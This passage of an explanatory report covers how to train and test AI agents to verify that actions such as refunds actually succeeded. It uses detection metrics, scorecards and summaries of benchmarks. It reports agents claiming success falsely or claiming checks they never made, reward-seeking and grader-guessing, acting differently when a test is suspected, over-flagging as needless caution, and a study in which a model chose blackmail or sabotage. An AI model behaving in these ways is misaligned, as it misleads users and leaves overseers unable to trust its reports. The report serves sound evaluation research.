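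An agent's written reasoning may not show whether it used the result of a check. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An agent could run a query and ignore the answer without leaving any written sign of it.

### Too much doubt

An agent trained with unreliable tools may distrust reliable ones. Suppose 30% of success messages are false in training, so the agent learns to state a 0.7 probability of success when it sees one. If it does the same with the first refund tool, where 97.9% of success messages are true, its average squared error is 0.098, nearly five times the 0.021 it would get by stating 0.979. It would also make checks that aren't worth making.

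About four-fifths of PALADIN's training examples contained failures, which could teach agents to suspect calls that had worked. The recovery rate doesn't measure this, because it counts only what happens after a failure. The average run with Gemma grew from about 2.1 steps to 3.2, but this isn't clear evidence of needless caution, because the earlier runs may have been shorter when the agent gave up early.

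Making faults as rare in training as they are in practice would bring back the weak signal described above. A better solution may be to vary the failure rate between environments and give the agent evidence of the rate in each one, such as a record of past checks. The agent would then have to estimate how reliable each tool is instead of assuming one rate for all of them.

The reward must also penalise unnecessary doubt. If it penalised only false claims of success, the agent could avoid every penalty by always writing "I could not confirm this". Under the squared-error loss, an agent that always reports a 0.5 probability of success loses 0.25 every time, which is a poor result when the tool nearly always works.

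### Carrying the habit over to new tools

An agent may learn to check refunds without learning to check anything else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied a similar problem with ethical behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it behaved badly in 22% of cases.

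Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The researchers achieved the same result with far less data by training the model on conversations, without tools, in which it advised users who faced dilemmas of their own. This model also did better on a broader test of its behaviour.

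The quality of the explanations mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. In another experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat training. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster.

For checking, the equivalent might be to train an agent to advise a user who isn't sure whether a payment arrived. The agent would have to explain why checking the same cache again proves nothing and why the user shouldn't pay again yet. It's uncertain whether this would work, because Kutasov and colleagues tested ethical choices rather than checking. An agent could understand why checking matters and still not know which query to run on an unfamiliar service.

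Developers already ask for some of this in their written standards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks Claude to work carefully even if nobody will check the result, and to be honest about what it did and how confident it is. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and says it aims for models that follow such policies and report truthfully on their actions.

A written standard changes behaviour only if training gets the model to follow it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values if they were first trained on documents about different standards.

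Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in closely related situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason at length. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

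These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the models, documents and tests differed. But developers can't safely assume that an agent that has read that careful agents check their work will check a new payment service. It is more dependable to train the agent on many kinds of tools and keep some others out of training, so that developers can test whether the habit of checking carries over to them.

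### Varied training and reward-seeking

Varied training may have a drawback. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

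An agent trained on a single refund tool can learn to query the payments database after each refund. If it trains on a hundred different tools, that habit earns reward in only one environment. Looking for independent evidence could earn reward in all of them, but so could guessing what the grader will look at. Using a simplified mathematical model, *Physics of RL* similarly concludes that enough variety in training environments can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if the agent is very unlikely to reason that way at the start.

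Evidence from real models is mixed. In the experiment described earlier, Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 acted on its beliefs about the grader more than an early version did. vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find it. That test used Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect may depend on the model or on how it was trained.

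If the grader always checks the true state, an agent that seeks reward and one that wants to know what happened will behave alike in training but could behave differently in use. The reward-seeking agent might stop checking if it believed that only the customer's impression counted, or check only the records it expected a grader to read. Teaching the reasons for a check may not prevent this, since Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in environments that encourage it. Developers would also have to remove opportunities to earn reward with a false report.

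## How to test whether an agent has the checking habit

Suppose a developer has trained an agent to check that its refunds went through. Few customers ask for a check, so the developer needs to test whether the agent checks without being told to. Telling it to issue a refund and confirm it in the database would show only that it can check.

### Checking when told and checking unprompted

A tester can give the agent the same task with and without a sentence asking it to confirm the result. If the agent checks only when asked, it is able to check but lacks the habit. If it doesn't check properly even when asked, it may not know which query to run.

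*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether agents check their work when told to. The agents worked in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and had to read some files, create an issue, write a report and verify the result. In all 32 fault-free runs with a neutral reminder and a known outcome, GPT-4.1 left the right issue and report. In 15 of them, it skipped required reads, the verification and the prescribed closing message, which a test of only the final state would have missed.

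The command-line study by Luo and colleagues is closer to a test of the habit, because the basic prompt didn't tell agents to test or inspect their work. The agents still checked nearly every finished solution. But programmers ordinarily run a program before handing it in, so the result may not carry over to refunds.

### Matched runs

To test the habit, the developer can build three versions of each task:

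| Version | Tool response | World state |
|---|---|---|
| **The action works** | "Refund issued" | The refund is there |
| **Silent failure** | "Refund issued" | There is no refund |
| **Loud failure** | An error message | There is no refund |

Everything else stays the same, including the customer's request and the starting database. The agent has an ordinary read-only tool that lists payments, and neither the instructions nor the tool descriptions mention checking. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct state and with the agent's report. A language-model judge that reads only the transcript would be a poor substitute, since such judges tend to mark confident reports as correct.

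The first two versions must look identical until the agent inspects the database. If the false message had slightly different wording, the agent could react to the wording. Comparing how often the agent checks in each version helps detect such differences. The rates should be equal because the agent has the same information in both. If it checks more often when the refund has failed, something in the test is revealing the failure.

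For the same reason, these two versions can't show whether the agent chooses sensibly when to check. Testing that requires actions with visibly different risks. A risky action might be a large refund through a tool whose documentation warns of lost writes, and a safe one might be a change to a display setting through a tool that reads back the stored value and returns it.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Twelve of its tasks require a change such as a train booking or a refund. The first attempt returns a status such as "pending" and a note that the result isn't confirmed. Each task has two versions, and the operation has taken effect in only one of them. The researchers compared the text of both versions to make sure the agent would see no difference.

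When an operation was set to return an unclear status, fifteen open-weight models completed 67 of 180 runs in which it had taken effect and 14 of 180 in which it hadn't. With an ordinary response, they completed 70 of 180. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if the agents mostly assumed success. In 235 of the 310 runs where an agent received the unclear status, it didn't succeed in either looking up the right record or retrying the operation.

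Those figures partly reflect weak models, since three of the fifteen completed none of the benchmark's 24 tasks even without complications. The note about an unconfirmed result is also a hint to check, so a false "Refund issued" message would be a harder test of the habit.

If a tester waits for agents to make their own mistakes, each agent will face different ones. In the study by Luo and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.8% of its wrong solutions and GPT-5.5 only 49.6%, but GPT-5.5 finished with 78.7% of tasks correct, compared with 26.6% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.5's remaining mistakes were probably harder to spot. Injecting the same failure for every agent removes this difference in difficulty.

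The program that scores the final state also needs testing. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes two kinds of error in the scoring programs of simulated robot benchmarks. Some programs give credit when the robot only passes through an accepted state, and others withhold it when the robot completes the task in a way the programmer didn't expect. A person can look for both errors by comparing a sample of final states with the original instructions.

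### What to measure

The first measure is how often the agent checks, with separate rates for risky and safe actions. The second, "failures caught", is the share of silent failures that the agent recognises. The third, the false-alarm rate, is the share of successful actions that it treats as failed.

The tester should report the share of failures that reach the user as false claims of success, along with the share of success claims that are true, which *Done Is Not Correct* calls claim precision. The tester should also count the actions that succeeded but the agent reports as failed or unconfirmed.

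When a check contradicts the agent's belief that an action succeeded, the agent should change both its next step and its report. The tester should score these separately, because an agent might send the refund again and still tell the customer that the first one arrived. Agents that rarely check will rarely see a contrary result, so the tester can give every agent the same recorded history, in which a query has just found no refund, and let it continue from there.

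Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a related measure in *Knowing When to Stop*. They gave coding agents repair tasks with an obstacle, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to change. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence to know how it should respond. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, 98.6% of runs reached that point, but about a third still continued until they hit the run limit. A test that checked only whether agents found the evidence would have passed nearly all of these runs.

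The last measure covers the extra calls, tokens and time that checking takes, and any harm the checks cause, such as deleting a file.

### Why false alarms matter

Kraishan's agents noticed a problem in 58.8% of silent failures, but they also reported one in 26.8% of successful calls. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people or machines pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

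d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, higher rates become positive and lower ones negative. For the two kinds of failure, this gives

silent failures: 0.222 − (−0.619) ≈ 0.84

loud failures: 1.359 − (−0.619) ≈ 1.98

Suppose the agent gives every tool result a suspicion score and flags any result that scores above a threshold. d′ measures how much higher faulty results score on average than good ones, relative to the ordinary variation between results. At a d′ of 0, the agent can't tell faulty results from good ones. Given one of each, it would pick out the faulty result about 72% of the time at a d′ of 0.84 and 92% of the time at a d′ of 1.98.

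An agent can detect more failures just by flagging more results, without getting better at telling good results from bad. With the same d′ of 0.84, an agent that flagged half of all good results would detect about 80% of silent failures, while one that flagged only 5% of good results would detect about 21%. A developer who looked only at the detection rate might mistake the first agent for a big improvement.

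The agents studied by Luo and colleagues detected 61.4% of wrong solutions, hardly more than the 58.8% in Kraishan's study. But they raised false alarms on just under 10% of correct solutions, so their d′ is about 1.6. They may have told wrong results from correct ones better than Kraishan's agents because they gathered new evidence by running tests, while Kraishan measured whether agents remarked on a result they had already received. The database query in the refund example, with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.9.

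These values assume that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for good and faulty results. Kraishan's sample also leaves a lot of uncertainty. For silent failures, d′ is 0.24 at the least favourable ends of the two confidence intervals and 1.48 at the most favourable ends.

### A scorecard for three agents

Three hypothetical agents each carry out 400 actions. The 200 safe actions all succeed, but 100 of the 200 risky ones fail silently. The payment service is down in those 100 cases, so the agent can report the failure but can't repair it. Every check has the same error rates as the database query, and the agents always believe the result.

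| | Never checks | Checks everything | Checks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks completed** | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **Checks on risky actions** | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| **Checks on safe actions** | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| **Failures caught** | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| **False alarms** | 0 of 300 | 15 of 300 | 5 of 300 |
| **False successes among failures** | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 19 of 100 |
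| **Success claims that are true** | 75.0% | 96.6% | 93.9% |
| **Total checks** | 0 | 400 | 190 |

All three agents have the same success rate, although the first misleads its user about every failure. If the agents could repair every failure they caught, the rates would be 75%, 97.5% and 95.3%. The first agent would then score clearly lower, but the other two would still score almost the same, even though one made more than twice as many checks.

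Failures are far more common in the test than in real use, so the developer has to reweight the results. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 real actions are risky and 2.1% of those fail silently, giving 21 failures. The agent that checks everything would make 10,000 checks, raise about 499 false alarms and leave about two false successes. The selective agent would make 1,350 checks, raise about 67 false alarms and leave about four false successes. The threshold calculated earlier determines whether catching two more failures is worth 8,650 more checks and 432 more false alarms.

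### What ThinkingBox measures

ThinkingBox, a large recent test, scores agents on the final state of the records. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, so ThinkingBox would fail the run. The test starts every attempt from a fresh copy of the records, lets the agent change them only through the tools for that task, and then retrieves them through functions the agent never sees. It accepts any sequence of steps that leads to the right records.

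The benchmark contains 507 business workflows in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each model 20 times on every workflow. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

| Model | Average success | Passed at least once | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 66.5% | 401 tasks | 241 tasks |
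| **GPT-5.4** | 65.4% | 462 tasks | 128 tasks |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 58.3% | 360 tasks | 231 tasks |
| **Kimi-K3** | 57.4% | 476 tasks | 68 tasks |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but there are almost twice as many tasks that Opus 5 passed every time. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ even more. The last column is more useful than the average for a company that wants to know which workflows it can leave to an agent.

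Li and colleagues also examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 80.9% of them, the agent had changed some data and ended with a normal closing message. In 67.2%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. Someone who looked only for these signs would have accepted most of the failed runs.

Microsoft sensibly concludes that agents should verify the state before they report success, but the benchmark doesn't show how many failures this would prevent. A tool may have correctly carried out a wrong request, so a final response without an error doesn't mean that the tool failed silently. In 77.6% of the failed runs, at least one field had the wrong value. Reading the value back wouldn't help an agent that had misunderstood the company's policy.

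ThinkingBox also grades 477 of its 507 tasks without using the agent's report, so it mostly can't distinguish a false claim of success from an honest report of failure. A developer could adapt it to test the checking habit by adding matched silent failures, recording which records the agent read after each change, and scoring the agent's closing message.

### A cheap test with a login page

A test can be much smaller than this. An independent developer had browser agents log in to a practice website, then checked whether the page showed a "Logout" link. The developer chose this check before the runs and never showed it to the agents.

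In 34 of 89 runs, Llama-3.3-70B logged in, correctly took the "Logout" link as evidence of success, then clicked it and reported success even though it was now logged out. The rate in individual sessions varied from 10% to 60%. When the developer added three links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" from first place to fourth, this happened in none of 26 runs. The agent no longer clicked the wrong link, but it was probably no better at knowing when to stop, so a test with only the second layout would have missed the problem.

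The developer also ran Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b 20 times each on the login and three other simple tasks. Both always passed the login, but 91 of the 160 runs ended in a false success and none in an honest failure. When the developer cut off the login session halfway, so that the login page reappeared, Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. This matches the larger studies, where agents also reported failures that were hard to miss.

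Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. If an agent does something in 18 of 20 runs, its true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. The hosting company later withdrew the Llama model, so the developer couldn't test whether adding a check would have fixed the problem. The browser also showed the agent the new page after each click, so the experiment tests what agents do with evidence they are shown. It provides little evidence about whether they would look for it themselves.

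### What can make the results misleading

An agent may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), earlier research found that frontier models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and 0.95 for records of agents' work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model's output so often included the suspicion that it was being tested.

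An agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. The episodes may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the suspicion made it more careful. If suspicion also led agents to check their actions more often, a test would make the checking habit look stronger than it is.

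An obviously broken tool is a particularly strong clue that the agent is being tested. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents with an impossible task often inferred that someone was testing whether they would make up data. A false success message is less suspicious because it looks like any other response until the agent checks. Testers can also reduce suspicion by letting most actions in a session succeed and placing the failures within long, ordinary tasks.

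A test can also overstate an agent's checking habit if it contains the same faults as the training. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a detector that caught all 50 planted failures in agents that read values from technical datasheets. But the researchers had planted the failures by withholding exactly the tools whose absence the detector looks for, and they warn that the score doesn't apply to silent failures in general. Similarly, an agent trained on refund tools that fail to save the refund could do well on tests with that fault and still miss a refund sent to the wrong card.

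This is another reason to keep some tools and kinds of faults out of training. Recordings of real tools can supply suitable faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran their monitor on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 tools, with no injected faults, and report that silent failures occur in these responses too.

Experience after training can also change the habit. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent's memory of earlier file tasks includes a note to trust clear success messages and skip further checks unless something looks wrong. That saves steps as long as the tools are reliable, but it would make the agent miss a false success message. A test of a copy without this memory wouldn't reveal the problem, so the tester should include whatever memory the agent will have when deployed.

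The inspection tool can also hint that the agent should check. A tool called "verify_refund" is a strong hint. A general tool that lists payments, which the agent also needs for other work, is a weaker one. The tester can rename the tool and see whether the agent checks less often. Hints can also be accidental. In the login experiment, the software once put a description of the injected fault into the agent's prompt at the critical step. Three versions of the test then showed no false successes, and the developer at first thought the failure had been prevented.

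Finally, an agent may claim a check it never made, or make one that couldn't have found the problem. Chen and colleagues let coding agents mark their finished work as "verified", but only the log of tool calls shows whether the mark is true, as in training. Counting calls isn't enough, because *Fidelity Is Not Enough* warns that an agent can fool the paper's detector by using the right tool on the wrong document. A call should count as a check only if it reads the relevant record after the last change, from a source that doesn't share the tool's error.

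Gupta included a fault that makes this difficult even for an honest agent, in which the verification tool returned a forged result without running any verification. In one experiment, GPT-4o mini produced the right files and issue in all 24 runs with this fault, but met the full requirements, which include a genuine verification, in only one. With a neutral reminder and the chance of another turn, it met them in 23. An agent that accepts the forged result and reports that it has verified its work hasn't made up a check, so the tester should record this separately from cases where the agent claims to have verified its work but never called the tool.
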